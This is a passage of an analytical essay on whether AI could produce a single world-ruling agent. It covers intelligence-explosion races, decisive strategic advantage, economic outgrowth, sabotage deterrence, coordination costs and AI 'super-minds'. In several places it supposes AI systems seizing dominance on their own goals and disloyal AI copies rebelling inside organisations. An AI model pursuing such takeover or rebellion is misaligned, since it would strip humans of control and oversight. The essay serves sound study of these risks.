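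AI might also help people to resist. If citizens had AI advisers that reliably served them, they could ask whether a reform would leave them powerless and, if so, vote against it. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would drift into disempowerment without noticing. However, people might understand the danger and still be unable to avoid it. For example, a country might automate its army because its neighbour had done so.

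Institutions also restrain each other. Courts overrule ministries, newspapers expose companies, and firms that treat customers badly may lose them to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can also influence each other in ways that harm people, as when the tobacco industry used its money to sway both governments and public opinion. That is a fair warning, though one harmful influence does not remove every restraint. Competition also has mixed effects. A bank that lets customers speak to a person will gain business if they are willing to pay for it, but lose business if they always choose a cheaper bank that uses machines.

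### From many Leviathans to one

People could lose their influence over the world without any singleton forming. Many automated states and companies could ignore human wishes while still fighting each other. Rivalry is one of the main causes of gradual disempowerment, since states adopt AI partly to keep up with other states. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop differently because their laws and institutions differ. If he is right, a single worldwide Leviathan is less likely, even if each of the three becomes more automated.

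AI might even weaken the Leviathans that exist now. The economist Samuel Hammond argued in his 2023 essays *AI and Leviathan* that AI could spread through society faster than governments can adapt. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control its citizens, and an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy as private groups with powerful AI become more capable than the state. The paper proposes technical safeguards and institutions with meaningful human oversight to keep societies between the two. An absent Leviathan would leave the world further from a singleton than it is today.

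Since the 1990s, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and others have described the internet, together with the people and computers it connects, as an emerging "global brain". The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that AI services could link up into a "megasystem" in which people are merely nodes. She thinks this creates a control problem, because systems that are safe individually may behave dangerously in combination. But connecting people and computers is not enough to make them a single agent. Two armies can use the same internet to fight each other, and a megasystem could behave in ways nobody intended without having any goals of its own.

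Many Leviathans would become one only if they acquired a common way to settle their conflicts and the power to enforce the result. Two countries might begin by letting their automated customs systems share data. Later they might accept each other's customs decisions and send disputes to a joint system, then do the same with taxes, policing and defence. This would be an alliance as long as either country could realistically withdraw, but it would be closer to one state if both had dismantled the systems and lost the skills they would need to govern separately, even if the treaty still gave them the right to leave. To be a singleton, it would also have to bring in every other country within reach, or be able to stop those countries from threatening it.

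## Could one AI project outrun all the others?

Countries merging their institutions treaty by treaty would probably need decades to become a single agent. One AI project might reach supremacy much faster by improving its systems so quickly that nobody else could catch up or resist. The project could be a company, a government programme or an alliance. Whoever controlled the project could then form a singleton. If nobody controlled the AI system, it could form one itself.

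The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether such an explosion would happen in one place. Yudkowsky thought that a small team's system might improve itself to a superhuman level within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate innovations, which developers would trade and copy, so the whole economy would speed up together.

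In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the answer depends largely on how long AI takes to rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the rise took hours or days, the first project would probably finish it before the second had begun it. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side. He thought either outcome was possible if it took months or years.

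### The argument in four steps

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the current version of this argument the "dominance doctrine". It has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most AI research, so human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress.
2. The leading project has the best AI researchers, so its lead grows.
3. The lead becomes a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination.
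4. The leader uses this advantage to stop its rivals' AI programmes, by threats or by force.

For the third step, Amadori and colleagues list technologies such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and factories that run themselves. The fourth step need not involve an attack. They quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that the United States could offer its rivals a deal once they knew they could not win. The rivals would accept limits on AI in return for sharing its peaceful benefits and keeping control of their own affairs.

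Any one of the steps could fail even if the others succeeded. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. It had few bombs at first, so its advantage may not have been decisive, and a preventive war would have horrified many Americans. The fourth step therefore requires a leader both willing and able to dominate, though an AI system pursuing its own goals might have fewer scruples about doing so.

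### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one four months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower, though the difference between them keeps growing.

The result is very different if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose capability equals 1/(T − t), where t is the number of months from now and T is the month when capability would become infinite. If T is 12 for the leader and 16 for the follower, the leader is (16 − t)/(12 − t) times as capable as the follower, and this ratio rises as t approaches 12. If each project instead adds the same amount of capability every month, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. The last column of the table assumes the leader starts with twelve months of progress and the follower with eight.

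| Month | Doubling every four months | Accelerating growth | Same amount added each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 1.21 |
| 11.9 | 2 | 41 | 1.20 |

The follower is four months behind in every column, but this small lead becomes overwhelming only if growth keeps speeding up. The second step therefore depends on how growth changes over time.

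No real system can become infinitely capable, so an accelerating curve has to flatten. Suppose it flattens at 100 times the leader's starting level. The leader would get there just before month 12, when it would be 34 times as capable as the follower. If nobody interfered, the follower would reach the same level four months later. The leader would be at least ten times as capable as the follower for a little over three months, and would have to make its advantage permanent in that time.

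These ratios also wrongly treat capability as one quantity. A project that designs algorithms 34 times as fast as its rival will not necessarily be 34 times as good at building drones or governing a continent.

### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

To work out which kind of growth to expect, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure the loop's strength by how much faster researchers and AI systems would find improvements if existing algorithms became 1% more efficient, with the number of people and chips held fixed.

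If the answer is less than 1%, growth slows unless people keep adding resources. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and above 1% it accelerates by itself. The accelerating curve in the table corresponds to 2%. So AI can do all of its own research without causing an explosion, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests of AI models. In recent data, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, which suggests that it takes three times the effort to get three times the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain would therefore have to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

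The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Staff at Anthropic estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. If AI had made no difference to their productivity at the start of that period, the gain was about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop would need.

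Even 9% is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold gain comes from staff reports on their own work, and research also depends on chips and experiments. But the average could hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. A note by two of the paper's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

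Developers' assessments also suggest that the first step is incomplete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI is speeding up the company's research but cannot yet design and develop its successor alone. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and found that the model did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

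The research organisation Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 imply a rate of about 16. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, each point represents the same percentage gain in capability, so a steady rise in the index means exponential growth. The figures therefore look more like exponential growth that became faster in 2024 than growth whose rate keeps rising. However, the two are hard to tell apart early on. In the example above, the leader's ratio rises only from 1.33 to 1.67 in the first six months.

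Bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration after it starts. AI may need more chips to test its ideas, or data that it cannot produce itself. It may also improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and making that part free would save only $500,000 more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations, which they call "growth spurts". *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the AI research blog Interconnects, goes further and predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential.

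An acceleration could also be too narrow for the third step. AI may improve fastest at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, and more slowly at messier work. A project that led only in such tasks might be extremely dangerous in cyberspace but still depend on other people's factories and armies.

### How long have leads lasted?

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had led for nearly as long. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the top position in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

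A developer can lead for longer than any of its models, because it may replace one leading model with another. OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row, although its o1-mini led for only 96 of them before o1 overtook it. However, Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but each score was uncertain by several points, so it would be more accurate to call them tied.

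Developers further behind also follow fairly closely. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it was not significantly worse than an older leader. When it required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

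The real gaps may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers optimise more heavily for the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their best models. If a company automated its research, it might keep its best system for its own use, and its lead would not appear in the index until later.

So far, this record supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky. Several large companies have repeatedly overtaken each other, and no small team has left the rest behind. But people still did much of the research during this time, so the record is weak evidence about the period Yudkowsky had in mind. Short leads also don't rule out a runaway winner. If growth accelerated as in the table, a seven-week lead would make the leader 17 times as capable by month 11.9.

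### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by becoming much richer. The researcher Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He thinks AI could make economic growth much faster, because an economy that can build its own workers can use extra output to make more workers, who produce still more output. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

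In his simplest model, a country's output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The curve accelerates as before, but a larger economy reaches the steep part sooner. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. If the first country's output would reach infinity in year 20, the second's would do so in year 30. The first country's economy would grow from 1.5 times the size of the second's at the start to 11 times its size in year 19.

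The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share if it led in AI, because a gain like the one Britain made on other countries during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

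No country could easily pull ahead of the others alone, because supply chains cross so many borders. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if ending trade temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, the larger economy would still be larger. If its output doubled every few months or weeks, it would also recover soon. And it could negotiate terms that kept it ahead by threatening to stop trading.

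A country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay far richer even after others had copied its technology. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if others saw what it was trying to do.

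A single company would find all this much harder. The world's buildings, machines and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI began with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work, but he later thought much faster growth was more plausible. The company would also have to stay well coordinated at an enormous size and persuade its government not to intervene. Davidson considers this outcome plausible but unlikely.

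### Copying the leader

Davidson finds one objection to his argument fairly convincing: followers can copy the leader. Finding out what works is slow and expensive, but repeating it is much easier. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with. The graph alone helped others build similar systems. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of systems the leader sells, or take apart the leader's robots.

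A leader could keep its best systems secret, but that would limit its access to the foreign workers, factories and raw materials it needs to get the most from its AI, and to foreign customers whose money helps buy more chips. If American AI taught a German factory to make better robots, the robots and much of the knowledge would be in Germany. A government might ban such deals, but it would have to overrule its own companies, which would fear losing the business to competitors.

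The leaks that have kept recent leads short may become less common if AI systems do nearly all the research. Far fewer people would know anything worth stealing, and spies could not simply get hired. A more capable system might also be better at defending its developer's computers.

Copying also takes time. If rivals copy each discovery four months after the leader makes it, they will always be four months behind. With exponential growth, they would be half as capable as the leader and could probably defend themselves, but with accelerating growth, they would face the 41-fold gap in the table. Leaks would prevent the leader from dominating only if the delay became very short or growth did not accelerate for long.

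### Sabotage and deterrence

Rivals may try to stop a leading project before it wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a rival's training runs. If those failed, it could attack power stations or data centres. On their account, the threat of sabotage would deter states from openly bidding for dominance.

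Sabotage only has to delay the leading project by the length of its lead. In the four-month example, an attack that delayed the leader by four months would leave the two projects level. The largest data centres are also hard to hide and much easier to damage than underground missile silos.

Rivals would struggle to know when to attack. The leader in the example is only three times as capable at month 10 and nine times at month 11.5. A rival that waited for clear proof could have just two weeks left, but attacking at the first suspicion might start a war over an ordinary research project. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but they may miss a breakthrough in algorithms that makes existing chips much more productive. A nuclear state might also continue its project because it believes nobody would dare to bomb its data centres.

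Deterrence could still slow a race, particularly if states agreed beforehand what they would not tolerate and let each other check for violations. It works best while rivals are close enough in capability to hurt each other, so states would have to establish it early. It is much weaker against a company or an AI system whose government does not realise what it is doing.

### Stronger than everyone together

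To form a singleton by force, a project must be able to defeat all its opponents at once. A project that is twice as capable as each of three rivals has only 40% of the four projects' combined capability. States have often joined forces against the strongest among them, as the European powers eventually did against Napoleon.

Followers who combine forces only at the end gain little time if growth accelerates. In the four-month example, the leader becomes more capable at month 10 than three equal followers combined. With ten followers, it would pass their total less than seven weeks later.

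Allies who pool their research at the start could do much better. Two followers that combined their capability completely would begin with one and a half times as much as the leader, and their curve would reach infinity in month 8 instead of month 12, making them the runaway winner. This estimate is too generous, because two projects have often made the same discoveries, which can't be counted twice. Pooling would help even less if the leader's systems could do work that no number of weaker ones could. Still, a leader with a modest advantage has good reason to fear an early coalition.

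Coalitions are hard to hold together. Each member would prefer the others to bear the burden, and the leader could tempt some of them away with cheap access to its AI. The leader might also have the larger coalition, as it would if the United States and its allies acted together to outgrow authoritarian countries. That could create one dominant bloc, but it would not be a singleton if its members could still overrule or fight each other.

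Such a bloc might itself split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the winners together, and that a country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

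## Would AI remove the limits on how large one organisation can grow?

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would still have to hold itself together, which large organisations have always found difficult. Empires break up, and big companies become slow and wasteful. If AI made large organisations much easier to manage, one might gradually absorb all the others, even if no project had a sudden breakthrough.

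Human groups have grown from bands and villages into states and multinational companies. On one view, they have not grown further because of coordination costs, which are the losses that come from bargaining, monitoring, lost information and conflicting interests among a group's members. On this view, AI will reduce these losses, so groups will keep growing until only one remains. Bostrom relies on the historical part of this argument when he says that extrapolating the trend points to a singleton.

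### Have political units kept growing?

In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, when most were self-governing villages. He put the current number at 193 and thought this decline pointed to the political unification of the world.

Carneiro's *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) had explained the trend by arguing that war created larger units mainly where the losers had nowhere to go. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move to another part of the forest. In the desert valleys of coastal Peru, it had to stay and submit, and villages there grew into chiefdoms and then states. The whole Earth now resembles those valleys because the losers of a war have no free land to move to, at least until people can settle beyond Earth.

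A simple count of states gives Russia and Tuvalu equal weight. To avoid this, the political scientist Rein Taagepera calculated an "effective number" of states in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). He squared each state's share of the world's land, added up the squares and divided one by the total. Four states with equal shares would have an effective number of 4, but if one held 70% of the land and the others 10% each, the number would be 1.9.

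By this measure, the world went from perhaps a million political units before the first Egyptian states formed, around 3000 BC, to 24 in 1995. The number fluctuated a great deal, but the trend was for it to halve about every 365 years. If that continued, it would reach one around the year 3800, or about 4300 if measured by population instead of land. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) later changed the dates to 3700 and 5000, and warned that projections are not predictions. Earlier projections by Raoul Naroll and Carneiro had put a world state much sooner, while Marano's had come fairly close to Taagepera's first date.

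| Projection | World state expected around |
|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | 3500 |
| Taagepera, by land area | 3800 |
| Taagepera, by population | 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, by land area | 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, by population | 5000 |

The dates are nearly 3,000 years apart, so they are not much use as forecasts. Naroll's date depended partly on the assumption that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later.

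The population figures also cast doubt on the trend. The effective number by population had fallen to about 5 by AD 100, was about 5 again after 1800, and had risen to 15 by 1995. So although the largest states have taken in more land over the past 1,900 years, they have not, on average, governed a larger share of humanity. Much of that land was steppe, desert or tundra, and Taagepera points out that almost no such land remains unclaimed. To set a new record, a state will have to take land from other states or persuade them to join.

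Over the past century, the number of states has risen instead. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because colonial empires broke up. The effective number by land area rose from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 24 in 1995. At its average rate, the long-term trend would take about 500 years to undo that increase. But the 1925 figure was unusually low, and even the 1995 figure was slightly below the trend line. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of the sizes of cities and empires, argues that the trend is continuing in other ways. Each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and international organisations have appeared. However, these organisations cannot yet overrule their strongest members.

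In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt reached a similar conclusion without extrapolating. He argued that people and groups fight to make others recognise them as equals, and that these fights become too damaging as weapons grow more destructive. In his view, only a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force could be a stable solution, and he guessed that one would emerge within 100 to 200 years.

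Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that nothing in politics is inevitable if people can choose. Wendt had said that choices matter along the way, but that every path ends in a world state. Shannon's position is more convincing, because people could also respond to dangerous weapons with treaties between independent states, or destroy each other before they found any solution. Wendt's mechanism might also fail in a world of machines, because machines may not care about recognition.

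### Why firms and empires stop growing

An empire that conquers land gains resources to conquer more. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks why ancient Egypt did not therefore grow into a world government. He answers that a pharaoh cannot do everything himself. He must rely on generals, who may decide to become pharaoh themselves, and on officials, who may keep the taxes they collect. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who has different interests.

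Carneiro describes two American chiefdoms that dealt with the problem in different ways. The rulers of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left conquered chiefs in charge of their own people, and around 1560 one of those chiefs stopped paying tribute and broke away. In Virginia half a century later, Powhatan ruled 163 villages and had replaced the lesser chiefs with his brothers and sons, who were more likely to stay loyal. That made his chiefdom stronger, but a ruler has a limited number of close relatives to appoint.

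Large organisations also lose information. Suppose every manager supervises ten people, and 90% of what matters survives each time a report goes up a level. In an organisation with 1,000 workers at the bottom, reports go up three levels and 73% of the information reaches the top. With a million workers, reports go up six levels and 53% reaches the top. Employees may also leave out whatever makes them look bad.

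Better ways of managing distant officials have allowed states to grow before. Taagepera attributes a sudden increase in their size around 600 BC to what the historian William McNeill called "government at a distance". The largest state before then had covered about 1.1 million square kilometres, while Persia reached 5.5 million. Persia set up relay stations to carry messages quickly, and China later divided power in each province among three officials who watched each other.

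This is good evidence that coordination costs limit size and that new techniques can raise the limit. But China developed similar techniques within a few centuries, so the result was several large empires instead of one. These empires also lasted no longer than earlier ones. Large states have spent a median of 130 years at more than half their greatest size, and Taagepera found no change in this over 5,000 years.

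In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase described another reason for firms to stop growing. A firm can either do a job itself or pay another firm to do it, and it should grow until organising one more job internally costs as much as buying it from outside. AI could make firms larger by making them easier to manage, or keep them small by making contracts with other firms cheaper to write and enforce. Anyone who predicts a single giant firm has to show that AI will cut the cost of organising work internally by more than it cuts the cost of buying it from outside.

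### A workforce of copies

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave a reason to expect AI to remove these limits in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Employees have different values from their employers and from each other, and much of management is dealing with the results. If all a company's workers were AI systems loyal to its chief executive, the company would have no office politics and little need to check whether anyone was working for themselves. Companies with different owners would not have this advantage when they contracted with each other.

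Large firms already have an advantage in many industries. A large firm can spread the cost of research over more sales, and a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Even a merger of two monopolies can benefit everyone. Suppose one company makes all the engines and another makes all the cars. Suppose also that production costs nothing and the number of cars sold is 100 minus the price. If each company sets the price that earns it the most, an engine will cost 50 and a car 75. They will sell 25 cars and earn 1,875 between them. If they merged, they would charge 50 for a car, sell 50 cars and earn 2,500.

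Wei Dai argued that coordination costs stop companies from continuing to merge, because these costs rise faster than the number of people involved. Without them, he saw no efficiency reason against having copies of one AI run the whole economy. He thought some countries might realise this, nationalise their industries and put a single AI in charge, and that they could then outcompete countries that refused.

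This argument assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably loyal. If they can't, a company that runs a million copies of one system could have the same hidden flaw in all of them. The argument also assumes that efficiency decides how large organisations grow, although governments often break up monopolies or protect small producers even when this reduces efficiency. Competition between countries would make such policies harder to maintain, but a country with rich resources or strong allies might still be able to keep them.

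The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he is only 25% sure his picture is roughly right. In his example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn, so much less information would be lost on its way to the top.

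Such a company could also copy itself. Patel takes up a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market. Gwern's answer is that companies are made up of people, who can't be copied. An AI company could copy a successful team, or its entire staff, and set the copies to work in a new industry.

Patel still doubts that one "gigafirm" would inevitably take over. Companies learn from profits and losses whether their plans work, and a company that grew too large might lose track of what its customers wanted. If customers had nowhere else to go, it could make high profits from bad products. It might avoid this by letting its departments compete for computing power, but somebody would have to choose how to measure their success, and a bad choice would affect the whole economy. Patel also expects shareholders to struggle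 to supervise AI managers who know vastly more than they do, so copying may worsen the principal-agent problem between shareholders and managers even if it solves the problem within the firm.

### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

Even a headquarters that could trust its staff completely might do better to let them make many decisions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is never available to a single mind. Much of it is local and soon out of date. One person knows about a half-empty lorry, and another knows about spare stock in a warehouse. People also know many things they cannot easily put into words. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to decide, with prices keeping everyone's decisions compatible.

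Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send anywhere, and it lets one decision-maker process much more of that data. A shopkeeper used to know best which flavour of ice cream her customers liked. Today a retailer's head office may know better, because it has live sales figures from every till.

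Their model can describe a chain of cafés. If local managers own the cafés, they work harder to improve them, because they would keep something valuable even if they fell out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can make them work better together. Central ownership produces more in total whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of cafés and K is the number that headquarters can keep track of. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could produce alone.

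Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafés, λ must be above 12 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can keep track of 50, λ must be above 2.4, and if it can keep track of all 100, λ must be above 1.2. Central ownership can also be better at lower values of λ, since these thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. However, if managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, local ownership is better in the model, in line with Hayek's view.

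In this model, the advantage of local ownership is that it motivates people. Copies that already shared headquarters' goals would work just as hard without owning anything, so Wei Dai's workforce of copies would make the case for centralisation even stronger.

Some companies began to centralise long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. In American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links larger firms to heavier spending on information technology. Other causes probably contributed to the rise, including private-equity firms that buy up small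 businesses, and the sector is still far from being controlled by a single firm.

Parts of Hayek's argument still hold. AI may do badly in rare situations that provide little data, and may struggle to predict unusual tastes. Some decisions must be made faster than a signal can travel to headquarters and back. Laws may require a human decision-maker, and many people would want a human judge even if a machine were more accurate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept all this but expect these exceptions to cover a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

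They also mention a difficulty that may not shrink. AI systems create new situations that nobody planned for, so a central planner would have to predict an economy full of machines that kept getting cleverer. More computing power would help the planner but also make the economy harder to predict. A planner whose own copies ran every business would avoid much of this problem, because it would not need to outguess them, but one with powerful rivals would still face it.

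AI can also spread centrally held knowledge outwards. If a small café could cheaply obtain the expertise of a large chain's head office, it would have less reason to join the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralisation to win where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other, as in a supply chain. The outcome is much less clear for parts that are more independent, such as two cafés in different cities.

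### From cells to super-minds

Millidge thinks AI systems that could share their thoughts directly might go beyond forming large companies and join together into what he calls "super-minds". An AI ruler could send a copy of itself in place of a general and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge compares this with the origin of multicellular life, when cells that used to live independently formed far larger bodies. Cells could then specialise, as liver cells do, because they no longer had to be able to survive alone.

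*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, a LessWrong essay, makes a similar argument about markets. It describes prices and contracts as ways for people to cooperate when they cannot see into each other's minds or copy each other's skills. Minds that could do both would not need to trade, just as the two halves of a brain do not.

Millidge thinks this might recreate the singleton. Once members did better than outsiders, more minds would join, which would make membership even more attractive. He expects a super-mind that grew this way to have fairly broad values, since few minds would join one devoted to making paperclips. He also suggests that a singleton becomes more likely over time, because a world can become one but cannot stop being one.

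That last point assumes that singletons never fall apart. Even if they don't, a singleton isn't certain to form if the chance of forming one shrinks fast enough. For example, if the chance were 10% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never reach 20%.

Minds might also join together only for a while. Some slime moulds live as single cells, gather into one body to reproduce, and then scatter again. Millidge thinks AI systems could do something similar, forming a super-mind for a project and separating when it is finished.

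### Why has no organism taken over?

In billions of years of evolution, no organism has displaced all the others. Even plankton, which compete fiercely in water that is much the same over large areas, remain extremely diverse. Millidge gives several reasons why AIs might also remain diverse.

One limit is diminishing returns. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another, and extra intelligence may bring smaller and smaller benefits. This is a serious problem for the argument from coordination costs, because Wei Dai's copies would only remove a disadvantage of being large, and an organisation will not take over unless size also brings an advantage. If a firm twice the size produced exactly twice as much, it would have no advantage over two separate firms. Many industries do have economies of scale, but nobody knows whether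 these would continue up to the size of the world economy.

The need for specialists is a weaker objection, because one agent can contain many of them, as a human body does. New species also create niches for others, such as parasites and scavengers, but a large organisation could try to fill those niches itself.

Success can also make an organism vulnerable. As a species becomes more common, its competitors and parasites gain more by adapting to it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. In the 1840s, many Irish farmers depended on one variety of potato, and a single disease ruined harvest after harvest. An economy run by copies of one AI could have the same weakness, because an attacker who found a flaw in one copy could use it against all of them.

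However, nobody is in charge of an ecosystem. A plankton species cannot foresee its next parasite, whereas an AI organisation might detect a rival early and stop it. It could also protect itself by running several different kinds of AI. Humans are an exception to the rule that no animal takes over, since they and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals many times over. But they became dominant as many competing groups, so their success is not evidence for a single agent. The ecological argument works best while rivals are strong enough for their counter-strategies to matter.

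### Can a group without rivals hold together?

Biologists call the origin of multicellular bodies a *major evolutionary transition*, in which individuals that used to reproduce separately began to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. In any such group, a member can gain by taking more than its share, as a cancer cell does when it multiplies at the body's expense. But groups with many cheats tend to lose to groups with few, so competition between groups helps limit cheating.

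*Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* applies this reasoning to human history, with war as the main form of competition between groups. It also discusses whether societies will keep growing until one covers the globe. A world-sized society would have no neighbours to fight, so this kind of selection would stop. Animals have good defences against cancer partly because animals with poor defences left fewer descendants. If a world-sized organisation had poor defences against internal rebellion, there would be no better-defended rival to replace it. Millidge calls rebellion inside a super-mind "mind cancer" and thinks alignment would have to be the defence.

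A designed organisation would not have to wait for natural selection to produce its defences. It could keep those it had developed when it still had rivals, test new ones on some of its own divisions and inspect its members' thoughts for signs of disloyalty. But it would have to judge for itself whether the tests were hard enough, and after a long period of peace it might relax them to save money.

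The lack of rivals could weaken an organisation only after it had won, because while two large blocs remained, each would still have an enemy to keep it disciplined. This objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a world-sized organisation would last, but not much reason to doubt that one could form.

### Copies that grow apart

Wei Dai's argument works only while the copies remain alike. A copy that has run a steel mill for five years will have learned different things from one that has run a hospital. One commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* pointed out that if AI systems learn by changing their own parameters, they may become too different to share skills as easily as files. Another argued that even identical systems become specialists when people give them different information. The author replied that most jobs need little knowledge that a general system would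 lack, and that a summary could usually supply the rest.

Copies might know different things, which would bring back the problem of lost information, though AI systems could probably handle it much better than people do. They could also come to want different things, which would bring back the problem of the disloyal general. Headquarters could replace every copy with a fresh one each month, but the fresh copy would know nothing about the steel mill. If it inherited the old copy's experience, it might inherit the changed values too. The problem would be worse in space, where copies might go for years without contact.

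The values of AI copies would have to drift a long way before the copies became as hard to manage as people, who start out with different values. So despite this drift, organisations could probably grow much larger than they are today. But even a little disloyalty could be dangerous in an organisation of a trillion copies. If one copy in a million rebelled, the organisation would face a million rebels, who might cooperate as easily as the loyal copies do.

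### From a few giants to one

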